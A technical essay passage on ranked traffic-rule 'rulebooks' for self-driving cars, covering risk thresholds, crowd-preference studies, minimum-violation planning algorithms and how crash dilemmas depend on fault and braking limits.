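Under the first score, a car that is already over the limit loses nothing more by going faster, so lower-ranked rules such as saving time determine its speed. The second score rewards the car for ending the violation sooner, even if that means driving at 65 km/h. The third favours the slower drive. All three are reasonable readings of "keep to the speed limit", and they differ only once the car has broken it. Because the car may have to break a ranked rule, engineers have to define what makes one violation worse than another, as well as what counts as a violation.

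### When the car can't know the outcome

These comparisons assume that the scores are known, but a planner has to choose before it can observe what other people do. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks replace each score with a measure of its risk, such as the average, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases. Each rule also has a threshold, and any risk below it counts as zero.

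Without thresholds, the top rule could determine nearly every decision. Almost any manoeuvre slightly changes the chance of hitting somebody, and in a strict ranking even a tiny improvement on the top rule outweighs everything below it. The car would have a reason to crawl past every pedestrian, as nuTonomy's taxi did in Singapore.

In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Probably nobody will step out, but if the car slows down, somebody may take this as an invitation to cross.

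| What the car does | Chance of a collision | Speed at impact | Lower-ranked rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 15 m/s | none |
| Slows gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | traffic flow, slightly |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 0 | – | traffic flow, comfort |
| Keeps its speed and moves 1 m out of its lane | 0 | – | lane keeping |

If a 0.1% chance of a collision is within the threshold, the car should keep its speed, since doing so breaks no other rule. Under a stricter threshold, it should brake hard or move over, depending on how far the lane-keeping rule allows it to stray. The ranking is the same in each case, with pedestrians at the top.

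Slowing gently makes a collision ten times as likely here, though many drivers would call it careful. With these numbers, it ranks best only if the threshold is set so that hitting a pedestrian at 13.2 m/s, or about 48 km/h, counts as acceptable. The probabilities are invented, and a real planner would have to estimate them. Still, the example shows that a company can rank pedestrian safety first in its rules and then greatly weaken that priority with a threshold.

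### Asking people which drive is more reasonable

A rulebook can be consistent and still rank trajectories in a way that most people would find odd. Helou, Dusi and colleagues tested this at Motional in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They simulated several drives through each of 92 traffic scenarios, then showed people two videos of the same scenario and asked which showed more reasonable driving. Sixty-five annotators, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, made 40,560 judgements of 1,682 pairs. All reported having driven at least 20,000 miles in North America.

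Driving experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. Its top priority was avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying in the drivable area. Speed limits and lane keeping ranked near the bottom. Helou and colleagues combined the annotators' votes into a single preference for each pair and compared it with the rulebook's.

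The rulebook left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. On the rest, it matched the annotators' combined preference 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A random forest, a learned model that combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% using the same 14 scores. The median annotator agreed with the combined preference on 84.1% of pairs. This last figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own votes counted toward the combined preference, but the effect is small with about 24 votes per pair.

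Annotators often disagreed, so no model could have come close to 100%, but disagreement doesn't account for all of the rulebook's errors. Helou and colleagues also tested a version of the rulebook that used a small decision tree for the undecided pairs. Where annotators were almost evenly split, it was right 57% of the time, little better than chance. Where at least nine in ten annotators agreed, it was right 87% of the time and got roughly 100 pairs wrong, while the random forest was right 93% of the time.

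One such pair shows a weakness of strict rankings. The car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right in one video and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the slight breach counted as worse, but all 14 annotators disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data, much like Wongpiromsarn's thresholds.

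In another pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and a vehicle in the other. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as the better outcome, and 29 of 34 annotators agreed. The random forest and a simpler learned model ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, even though about 14% of the pairs contained collisions they could have learned from. The accuracy figures count this mistake the same as a wrong answer about a few centimetres of clearance. A rulebook with pedestrians at the top can't make this mistake, provided the scores are right, so the random forest's lead of a few percentage points isn't a good reason to use it to make the choice.

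The study covers only a small part of driving. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users never reacted to the car. The videos did not always clearly show whether a collision had happened, which may explain some of the five votes for hitting the pedestrian.

### ScenicRules: more rules, in groups

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used the same judgements to test a larger rulebook of 19 rules collected from earlier research. Because 19 rules can be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, the researchers sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by road compliance, rules that enhance safety, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautionary measures. Progress and passenger comfort come last, and the researchers left them out of the comparison with people's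 judgements because the data didn't suit them.

This rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, compared with about 84% for a typical annotator and 78.4% for the Motional rulebook with its decision tree. Adjusting parameters such as clearance distances raised the figure to 81.8%. These differences are small, given that each result varied by about two percentage points depending on how the researchers split the data.

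Next, they kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the best order of the other groups in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could swap, and to 86.0% when any two could. Chang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on context. That is plausible, but the effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Each scenario has about 18 pairs, and the four remaining groups can be ordered in 24 ways. If the researchers chose and scored each order on the same pairs, as they appear to have done, some of the improvement would come from fitting noise.

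In one example from Chang and colleagues, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook favours a lane change to restore the clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the violation. The fitted ranking handles this by putting predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues point out that scoring violations according to who caused them could also prevent the error, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the same distinction when it assigns fault. Scoring by cause would be a more general solution than a new ranking for every scene.

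**Small changes of definition.** Chang and colleagues also varied how they defined some rules. By default, a car is on the correct side of the road only if its whole body is. When they checked only the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed on 69 pairs, and agreement fell from 81.0% to 79.0%. Changing how they classified vehicles as in front, left or right altered only 23 preferences, but in 251 cases a different rule decided the comparison. Two reasonable definitions of "in front" can therefore lead to the same choice for different reasons, which is awkward for anyone who values rulebooks for their explanations.

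Some definitions also need correcting. If the score for leaving the drivable area measures only how much of the car is outside it, the score stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so it doesn't penalize driving farther away. Chang and colleagues therefore added the square of the distance to the road. Their speed-limit score, however, is the square of the greatest excess over the limit, so, like robustness, it ignores how long the car speeds.

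The researchers then used the rulebook to look for failures in two driving programs in a simulator. One was a rule-based planner that follows a given path and corrects any deviation from it. The other was a planner trained by trial and error. The tests covered 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents reconstructed from Californian collision reports with the help of a language model. A search program ran each scenario 30 times, adjusting details such as speeds to provoke violations.

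Chang and colleagues summarized each run with an error value. They gave every rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In a complete ranking of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together. The error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, rescaled so that 1 means the car broke every rule.

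| Scenarios | Average error, rule-based | Average error, learned | Runs with a violation, rule-based | Runs with a violation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 | 76.6% | 96.9% |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.124 | 0.161 | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 | 98.0% | 92.7% |

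The rule-based planner did somewhat better in common scenarios but much worse in near-accidents, where its average error was about twice as high or more. But it was a simple path follower that didn't use the rulebook to choose trajectories, so its results aren't evidence against planners that do. The high violation rates are also a poor guide to ordinary driving, because the search was designed to find violations and breaking any single rule counted as one.

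The tests do show that the benchmark can distinguish between different failures. In one scenario, a car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left across its path. The car failed to yield and crashed in one run, and in another it swerved, avoided the crash and left the road. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded two failures, whereas the rulebook ranks the crash as worse if avoiding collisions outranks staying on the road.

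Both comparisons with people rely on the same 1,682 pairs, and Wongpiromsarn co-authored the original rulebook paper, *The Reasonable Crowd* and *ScenicRules*. Newer data would allow a more independent test. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult situations, trained raters scored possible trajectories from 0 to 10 on five dimensions, including legality. Unlike a vote between two videos, these scores show how much better one trajectory is than another. *DriveJudge* (2026) removes pairs from an earlier dataset when both trajectories are about equally reasonable. This reduces noise, but it also removes many of the close cases that a ranking is supposed to settle.

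### Who should decide

nuTonomy's engineers did not think that the ranking should be up to them. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability must become part of national and global regulations after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then choose the remaining rules and priorities as "implementation details". Apart from human safety at the top, they regard the order of every group of rules as open to discussion. The refinement theorem suits this division of labour, because a company that uses only the three permitted operations can't reverse a preference that the regulator has fixed.

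Existing law doesn't supply a ranking. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares British and American rules by what drivers must, may and may not do. Its British requirements include giving way to emergency vehicles when it is safe and displaying number plates at both ends of the car. Both are mandatory, but any sensible rulebook would rank giving way to an ambulance above displaying a number plate.

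The experts quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted more than strict legal compliance. Several said cars should follow the rules as people understand and apply them in everyday traffic, which varies from place to place. Surveys like *The Reasonable Crowd* can reveal such expectations, but paying 65 people to watch videos does not amount to a public debate, and Helou and colleagues did not present their rulebook as the correct one. Survey votes seem more useful for setting a clearance distance than for deciding whose safety comes first.

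A regulator could also use a rulebook to judge a drive afterwards. Xiao and colleagues propose a test in which a trajectory fails if a computer can find one that follows the rulebook better. They acknowledge that this is too strict, since a car would fail for passing a parked vehicle a centimetre closer than it had to, and they suggest a "provisional pass" for further investigation. The test also uses data on how everyone else moved, which the car did not have when it chose its trajectory.

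Wongpiromsarn proposes that developers take a regulator's rulebook and add their own risk measures and thresholds for use while driving. Developers would then make some of the most important decisions. In the example with the group on the pavement, a regulation that put pedestrians first but left the threshold open would allow one car to brake to a stop and another to drive past at full speed. A regulator that cares about the ranking would therefore also have to set the scores and thresholds of the top rules.

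## Computing the manoeuvre that breaks the least

A ranking of the rules lets a planner compare any two trajectories, but the planner still has to find the best one among endless combinations of steering, braking and timing. It has to do this quickly, because traffic keeps moving while it calculates. *Minimum-violation planning* is the search for the trajectory that breaks the ranked rules least when no trajectory satisfies them all.

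### Growing a tree and pricing the violations

Early synthesis programs reported failure if no controller could satisfy the whole specification. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tumova, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) presented a method that instead looks for a plan that satisfies the most important parts. The method worked on a fixed set of states, and *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extended it to a car that moves continuously. Emilio Frazzoli co-wrote both papers and, later, the rulebook paper.

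Reyes Castro and colleagues score a violation by the number of seconds that would have to be cut from a trajectory for the rest to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. They add up the scores within each priority class and compare trajectories lexicographically by class. Every trajectory must reach the destination, and if two are equally good on the rules, they choose the faster one. The definition in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) also combines a hierarchy of rule sets with a weight for each rule.

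Suppose the top class forbids collisions, the second requires the car to stay in the right lane, and each rule has a weight of 1. Passing the double-parked van with four seconds in the left lane scores (0, 4). A longer detour with seven seconds in that lane scores (0, 7), and scraping along the van for one second scores (1, 0), so the four-second pass ranks best of the three. Waiting behind the van would score (0, 0), but the car would never reach its destination.

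To find such a trajectory, the program grows a tree of possible movements, as RRT* does in nuTonomy's planner. Each point in the tree records the car's position and the state of a small automaton that tracks the rules. An automaton normally rejects any sequence that breaks its rule, so the researchers add transitions that let it continue with a penalty equal to the rule's weight multiplied by the duration of the violation. The program adds up these penalties along each branch. When a new branch reaches a known point with a lexicographically lower total, it replaces the old branch. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a self-driving vehicle built for on-demand city transport.

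This works because the penalties add up. If branch A has a lower total than branch B, it still does after both take the same next step. Robustness in signal temporal logic (STL) doesn't add up in this way, because it depends only on the worst moment. Suppose the worst violations so far are 1 on the top rule and 5 on the lower rule for branch A, and 2 and 0 for branch B. A is ahead on the top rule, so the tree drops B. If the only way forward then breaks the top rule by 3, both branches end up with a 3 on that rule, and B would have been the better choice because of its 0 on the lower rule.

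Halder, Kiltz and colleagues therefore consider searches that compare path costs in this way unsuitable for STL (*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, 2026). Wongpiromsarn describes a similar limit for rulebooks, where existing synthesis algorithms need scores that can be summed and risks measured as averages.

### One rule at a time

The *sequential method* needs no such property. The planner first finds the smallest possible violation of the top rule. Among the trajectories that achieve it, the planner then minimises the violation of the second rule, and so on down the ranking. Behind the van, the planner might first establish that the car can avoid a collision. It would then look for the collision-free trajectory that makes the most progress. If several tied, it would choose the one that strays least from the lane.

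The result is the lexicographic optimum if every step finds its optimum. But twelve rules require twelve optimisations, each with more constraints than the one before. If the first step returns a slightly larger violation than necessary, that error carries over to every later step.

### Giving up rules from the bottom

Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, instead start by enforcing every rule. They then relax rules, starting with the least important, until the car has a trajectory it can drive.

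They enforce the rules with *control barrier functions*. Such a function gives a number b that is positive while the car keeps a rule with something to spare and zero when it only just keeps it. For a clearance rule, b could be the distance to a parked vehicle minus the required clearance. The controller may choose only commands for which

db/dt ≥ −k·b

where k is a positive constant. If k is 0.5 per second and the car has 2 metres to spare, that margin may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. With 20 centimetres to spare, it may shrink by only 10 centimetres per second. The margin can therefore approach zero but never become negative.

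This condition is linear in the car's commands, so at each moment the computer only has to solve a *quadratic program*, a standard optimisation problem for which fast software exists. The condition also has to be smooth, but the distance between two rectangles isn't, because the nearest points can jump from a corner to an edge. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with overlapping discs and measure the distances between the discs' centres. The discs stick out a little at the sides, so the car keeps slightly more clearance than the rule requires.

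If no commands satisfy all the conditions, the program relaxes the lowest class of rules and tries again. With three classes, numbered from 1 for the least important to 3 for the most important, it relaxes them in this order:

none → 1 → 2 → 1 and 2 → 3 → 1 and 3 → 2 and 3 → all

The method relaxes a class of rules only after relaxing every combination of less important classes has failed. The program still penalises the car for breaking a relaxed rule. With N classes, the method can take up to 2^N attempts.

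Xiao and colleagues tested the method in three scenes with pedestrians, parked vehicles and another car in the next lane. The rules required more clearance at higher speeds and also set a minimum speed, so no trajectory could satisfy them all. The minimum speed ranked lowest, and the program relaxed it first. In two scenes the self-driving car slowed and drove past. In the third, where someone had just got out of a parked vehicle, it stopped behind that vehicle.

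Stopping was correct under the ranking because it broke only the least important rule, but Xiao and colleagues called it undesirable. They relaxed lane keeping by hand, against their own ranking, to get the car past, and suggested adding a "reach goal" rule ranked above lane keeping. Reyes Castro and colleagues did not have this problem because their car had to reach its goal.

The second scene shows another drawback of a strict ranking. When the car had to stay in its lane, its violation score for the minimum-speed rule was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it could stray slightly out of its lane, for a lane-keeping score of 0.124, the speed score fell to 0.111. The ranking forbids this trade, though many drivers would accept it.

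These results came from an offline version that was given everyone's movements in advance. An online version had data only from within 20 metres of the car, and it would have stopped behind the parked vehicles in all three scenes. To get the car past, the researchers moved the vehicles slightly aside in two scenes and relaxed lane keeping in the third.

Both versions were also too slow for a moving car. Each offline attempt required solving about 400 quadratic programs at 0.04 seconds each, or 16 seconds in total, and each scene took two or three attempts. The online version needed about 0.9 seconds per step. Both ran in Matlab, which is slow, so a production system would take less time.

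### Turning the ranking into a reward

Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, a group based mainly at NVIDIA, avoided the 2^N attempts by converting the ranking into a single reward. For N rules, numbered from the most important down, the reward is the sum over all rules of

a^(N−i+1) · s_i + ρ_i/N

Here s_i is 1 if the trajectory keeps rule i and 0 otherwise, ρ_i is the rule's robustness, rescaled to between −a/2 and a/2, and a is any number greater than 2.

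With three rules and a = 2.01, keeping the top rule earns 8.12 points, the second 4.04 and the third 2.01. A trajectory that keeps only the top rule therefore scores 2.07 points more than one that keeps only the other two, which earns 6.05. The robustness terms can narrow that gap by at most 2.01 points, so the first trajectory still scores higher. Veer and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of rules.

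The planner then searches in two stages. First, it builds rough trajectories from five choices in a row, each pairing one of two accelerations with one of three steering angles, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776 trajectories. A graphics processor generates and scores them in under 0.04 seconds. Second, the planner improves the best one with ten small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

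The second stage needs a smooth reward, so the researchers replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a steep curve. A trajectory that narrowly breaks a rule then gets some of the points for keeping it. The proof covers only the reward with the jump.

They ranked six rules for ordinary roads: don't collide, don't cross the solid line on the right, don't cross the dashed line on the left, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. In each scene a stationary vehicle is in the way.

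| Situation | What the ego vehicle does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| It is too fast to stop, and the left lane has a gap | changes lane | dashed line |
| It is too fast to stop, and another car blocks the left lane | passes on the shoulder | solid line |
| It is slow enough to stop, and another car blocks the left lane | stops | minimum speed |
| The vehicle is double-parked but leaves room in the lane | passes inside the lane | none |

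Nobody programmed these four responses individually, and all the settings stayed the same. When Veer and colleagues added a stop-sign rule for junctions, the car broke the minimum-speed rule to stop for a second. It then yielded to a crossing vehicle that was close but went ahead of one that was far away. Planning took about 0.1 seconds on average and at most 0.13 seconds. These figures come from a single run of each scene, in which the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move.

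In the third scene, the rules for both lane lines rank above the minimum-speed rule, so the car would presumably wait as long as the obstacle stayed there. Xiao's ranking had the same problem.

The reward has a more serious weakness when the car can't keep the top rule. It depends mainly on which rules a trajectory keeps, and hardly at all on how badly it breaks the others. If every trajectory ends in a collision, staying inside the lane lines earns a higher reward than hitting the other vehicle less hard. Rulebooks avoid this by scoring how badly each rule is broken.

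### Fixed weights and levels

Many planners use a simpler formula that multiplies each violation by a weight and adds up the results. With graded scores, the sum can't reproduce a strict ranking, however large the weights are.

Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping and its weight is 1,000 times as large. Trajectory A passes the van 20 centimetres too close and crosses the line by 1 metre, for a total of 200 + 1 = 201. Trajectory B stays in the lane but passes 20.05 centimetres too close, for a total of 200.5. B has the lower total, even though A should win under the ranking because its clearance is better by half a millimetre. Raising the weight to 10,000 still gives the wrong order when the clearances differ by less than a tenth of a millimetre. Because clearance varies continuously, every fixed weight fails for some small enough difference.

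A more complicated formula can't reproduce the ranking with one number either. It would have to give every possible top-priority score its own interval on the number line, with room for all the lower-priority scores. The intervals couldn't overlap, and each would contain at least one fraction. But the top-priority score can be any real number, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for every interval to have its own.

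Halder and colleagues get round this by sorting violations into a limited number of levels. Suppose there are three rules, each with four levels from 0 (kept) to 3 (badly broken). The total score is

16 × (level of rule 1) + 4 × (level of rule 2) + (level of rule 3)

A trajectory with levels (1, 0, 0) scores 16, while one with levels (0, 3, 3) scores 15, although it breaks both lower rules as badly as possible. The slightest recorded violation of the top rule therefore always outweighs any violations of the lower rules. The formula works like place value in ordinary numbers, where 100 is more than 99. In binary, each rule has its own group of digits, and a computer can combine the groups almost instantly. Halder and colleagues prove that the combined score always gives the same order as comparing the levels rule by rule.

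In the paper's example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the ranking puts avoiding collisions first, then progress, then lane keeping. Driving round the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5. Driving round it without returning scores 6 or 7, staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and colliding scores 48.

Levels also remove some of the oversensitivity of strict rankings. Without them, violations of (3.005, 100) count as better than (3.006, 2).

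But coarse levels can reverse the intended order. Suppose each clearance level spans 10 centimetres. One trajectory passes the van 11 centimetres too close and crosses the line by 50 centimetres. Another passes 19 centimetres too close and crosses the line by 30. Both have the same clearance level, so the planner compares them on lane keeping and chooses the second, even though it violates the more important clearance rule by more. The ranking is also still oversensitive at the edges of the levels, since violations of 19.9 and 20.1 centimetres fall into different levels and that difference outweighs every lower rule.

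Halder and colleagues measured this effect on 10,000 small artificial problems with eight rules, for which they could calculate the true optimum. The unnecessary violations shrank considerably as they added levels. In one example with coarse levels, the solution broke the second rule more than necessary but kept the third, which the true optimum had to break. Whether this trade is a mistake or a sensible choice depends on how strictly the engineers meant the rules to be ranked.

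### Twelve rules, an ambulance and 1,750 scenarios

Halder and colleagues then wrote twelve STL rules for a simulated car. The car's own speed and steering limits rank first, followed by avoiding collisions. The third rule requires the car to move aside and slow down when an ambulance is close. The lower rules cover distances to other road users, lane keeping, right of way at junctions, speed limits, traffic flow and comfort, with the schedule last. The top two rules are either kept or broken, and the other ten have 32 levels each. The combined score takes 52 bits, so it fits in one ordinary 64-bit number. Because the collision rule has only two levels, this planner, too, scores a light collision the same as a severe one, though Halder and colleagues point out that the levels could be divided differently.

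They also changed how STL measures violations. With standard robustness, a car that leaves its lane to pass an obstacle gets the same lane-keeping score whether or not it returns. Their version adds a term for how long the violation will continue.

The planner starts its search for a trajectory with a simple guess, such as driving straight on at the same speed. It makes 1,000 random variations of the steering and acceleration, simulates each one and scores it. It then shifts its guess towards the better ones and repeats the process with fewer and smaller variations. After 20 rounds and about 11,000 trajectories, it returns the best one it has found.

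In the main demonstration, the ego vehicle's goal is to turn left at a busy junction. Vehicles with priority are approaching from both sides, an ambulance is coming up from behind, and an impatient driver is waiting. The planner looks three seconds ahead and replans every 0.2 seconds throughout the 14-second scene.

After four seconds, the car has moved to the right to let the ambulance pass, because the ambulance rule ranks above lane keeping. The printed formula calls this condition "is-shifted-to-left", so checking what the planner enforced would require reading the code. After about eight seconds, the car is back in its lane and plans to cross. The impatient driver then cuts in, and the car brakes hard before following that vehicle. The planner assumed that all other vehicles would keep their present velocity, so it could not predict that a waiting driver would pull out.

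The new violation measure affected the car's behaviour in this scene. When the researchers used a measure that counts only time, the car drove off the road to make way for the ambulance and did not return to its lane.

The sequential method failed to find a solution in 51.3% of 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of test situations. Where it succeeded, its trajectories were nearly as good as those from the combined score, but it took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the new planner. This 13-fold difference is about what one would expect, because the sequential method runs twelve optimisations instead of one.

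The failure rate is weak evidence against the sequential method itself. Halder and colleagues ran the method with their own random search and discarded every sample that did not match the frozen values. A matching trajectory always exists, because the one found in the previous step matches them all, so the failures come from the search. A version that carried that trajectory forward would always have a trajectory to return. The failure rate is still good evidence that the sequential method works poorly with random sampling.

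Even at 0.38 seconds, the planner takes nearly twice as long as the 0.2 seconds between plans. A simulation can be paused while the planner runs, but on a road the planner would have to be faster or replan less often.

Halder and colleagues intend the minimum-violation planner as a last resort. In their design, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that keeps every rule, and a second program may try to repair a trajectory that doesn't. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail. Because its trajectories break rules by design, a human operator or an automatic check should approve them. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

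### What sampling can't guarantee

Halder's proof shows that the planner compares trajectories correctly, but not that it has found the best one, because a random search may never generate that trajectory.

Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that their tree converges to the best trajectory, with probability one, as the number of samples goes to infinity. A car has to stop the search after a fraction of a second, and the theorem doesn't limit how much worse the trajectory found by then may be than the best one. Halder's search also converges in theory, but not with a finite number of samples. Veer's method may settle on a trajectory that small adjustments can't improve, even if a very different manoeuvre would be better.

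In the CommonRoad tests, Halder and colleagues compared their planner with five other search programs, using about the same number of samples for each. Their planner did at least as well as the strongest of these, Frenetix, in 74.2% of the scenarios. Frenetix found a trajectory with a better score in the other 25.8%, so Halder's planner failed to find the trajectory that breaks the rules least in at least a quarter of the scenarios.

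On the 10,000 artificial problems, better tuning of the search cut the average gap between its score and the best possible score from 4.13% to 0.26%. But the top rules dominate the combined score, so even a gap this small can hide a large, unnecessary violation of a lower rule.

This also weakens the explanations engineers can give after an incident. They can show that the car chose the best trajectory among those it generated, but they would need a separate calculation to show that it had no better option.

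Wongpiromsarn offers a partial remedy, an algorithm that calculates how far its answer could be from the best one. It describes each possible plan by a few numbers and divides the range of plans into boxes. It assumes that a small change in the plan changes the risk of breaking a rule by no more than a known amount. Suppose the plan at the centre of a box has a risk of 0.30, and the risk elsewhere in the box differs from that by at most 0.10. Every plan in the box then has a risk of at least 0.20. If the algorithm has already found a plan with a risk of 0.15, it can discard the whole box.

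The algorithm splits the remaining boxes into smaller ones, which gives tighter limits, and works through the rules in order of priority. Once a rule's risk is below its accepted threshold, it only needs to discard plans above that threshold and can move on to the next rule. Whenever time runs out, it returns its best plan and a proven limit on how much better another plan could be. Wongpiromsarn tested it on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated motorway merge.

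The guarantee holds only if somebody supplies a correct limit on changes in risk. The number of boxes also grows very quickly with the detail of the plan. Halder's planner chooses a steering and an acceleration command for each of 15 steps, or 30 numbers. Halving the range of each number once would produce more than a billion boxes.

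## Emergencies in which every option breaks a rule

A planner that looks for the least bad trajectory can always return one, even when a crash is certain. Whether its choice is sensible depends on the order of the rules, how they score a crash, and whether the car has interpreted the scene correctly.

Some conflicts between rules are easy to resolve. Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane, but it can swerve across a double solid line into an empty lane. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions above respecting the line, so the car swerves, and hardly anyone would object. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, get the same result from a planner with constraints. It enforces both rules as long as some trajectory satisfies both. When none does, it turns them into soft constraints with very high penalties, and the penalty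 for a collision is higher than the penalty for crossing the line. They warn that every extra constraint makes it more likely that no trajectory satisfies them all.

The easy answer assumes that the other lane is empty. nuTonomy's engineers also tried the case where it isn't.

### A dilemma that depends on the brakes

The experiment used the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, set up for driving on the left. The engineers gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 m/s. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the engineers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s².

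If the car stays in its lane and brakes at the limit, it covers 9.5t − 1.75t² metres in t seconds, while the oncoming vehicle covers t metres. They meet when

9.5t − 1.75t² + t = 12

which gives t = 1.54 seconds. By then the ego vehicle has slowed to 9.5 − 3.5 × 1.54, or about 4.1 m/s (15 km/h), so it crashes.

But most cars can brake much harder than 3.5 m/s² on a dry road. At 8 m/s², this one would stop after 5.6 metres and 1.2 seconds, with about 5 metres to spare. Any braking limit above roughly 4.6 m/s² would have let it stop before contact. Even if the brakes took half a second to act, braking at 8 m/s² would reduce the impact speed to 0.5 m/s.

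The engineers needed an unavoidable crash for their demonstration, and the braking limit of 3.5 m/s² produced one. The dilemma would be real on snow, where the tyres might not be able to brake any harder, but on a dry road the limit protects comfort. A rulebook would normally rank comfort near the bottom, so the planner would sacrifice it first, but here the limit was a hard constraint that no rule could override. It is worth checking for such a limit before asking which vehicle a car should hit.

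Within that limit, the ranking decided the outcome. The engineers scored a collision by the self-driving car's expected forward speed at impact. With one rule for all collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. An extra metre, for example, would reduce the impact speed from 4.1 to 3.4 m/s.

The engineers then split the rule in two and ranked the rule against collisions that would be the ego vehicle's fault above the rule against collisions caused by somebody else. Now the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, because that collision, though harder, would not be the car's fault.

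Censi and colleagues write that this ranking "fully captures" Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The two agree here, since RSS allows an evasive swerve only if it doesn't cause another crash. But RSS also sets the distances a car must keep beforehand, which a ranking of crashes by fault does not do.

### Is a harder impact worth it to avoid blame?

A car that swerves into the driver in the opposite lane to soften its own crash harms an innocent person because of someone else's mistake. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, add that traffic rules work because people who follow them can rely on others to do the same. They also worry that pedestrians may step out in front of self-driving cars on purpose if they know the cars will always stop.

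Minimising harm without regard to fault creates bad incentives. Gerdes and Thornton repeat an example from the researcher Goodall, in which a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. Such a car would discourage motorcyclists from wearing helmets.

If a strict ranking puts fault first, avoiding blame outweighs preventing any amount of harm. Suppose a driver runs a red light, and the ego vehicle can either hit that driver's car at 10 m/s or swerve and scrape an empty parked van at 2 m/s. The scrape would be the ego vehicle's fault and the crash would not, so under this ranking the ego vehicle hits the car. A rule against harming people could prevent this if it ranked above fault. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their illustrative rulebook, but the experiment had no separate rule for it.

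Geisslinger and colleagues' planner instead gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger, but never ignores that risk completely. If it gave the driver who ran the red light half the weight of a blameless driver, it would still scrape the van. They admit that their software can't judge blame well. For example, sensor data may not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker.

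Fault is also hard to compute. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to provoke crashes with a self-driving car. They attributed a crash to the car if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it. Under three published models of such a driver, the car was responsible for 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the crashes. It was responsible under all three models in 73.8% of the crashes and under none in 2.2%, so the result depended on the choice of model in about a quarter of them. The models test whether a crash was avoidable, which isn't the same as legal fault, but legal fault would hardly be easier to program.

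George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, object that models like RSS don't explicitly account for who caused what. They propose measuring the share of another road user's collision-free options that an action takes away, compared with the action people would normally expect. A value of 1 means that the other road user has no collision-free options left. Somebody still has to define the expected action, and they mention RSS as one candidate for doing so.

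Fault therefore seems to work better as a tiebreaker than as the top rule in a strict ranking. In nuTonomy's experiment, the two impacts probably differed little in harm, and staying in the lane was a reasonable choice. A planner that considered fault only when impact speeds were similar would also stay in the lane in that experiment, but it would not hit the red-light driver at 10 m/s.

### How strict rankings fail

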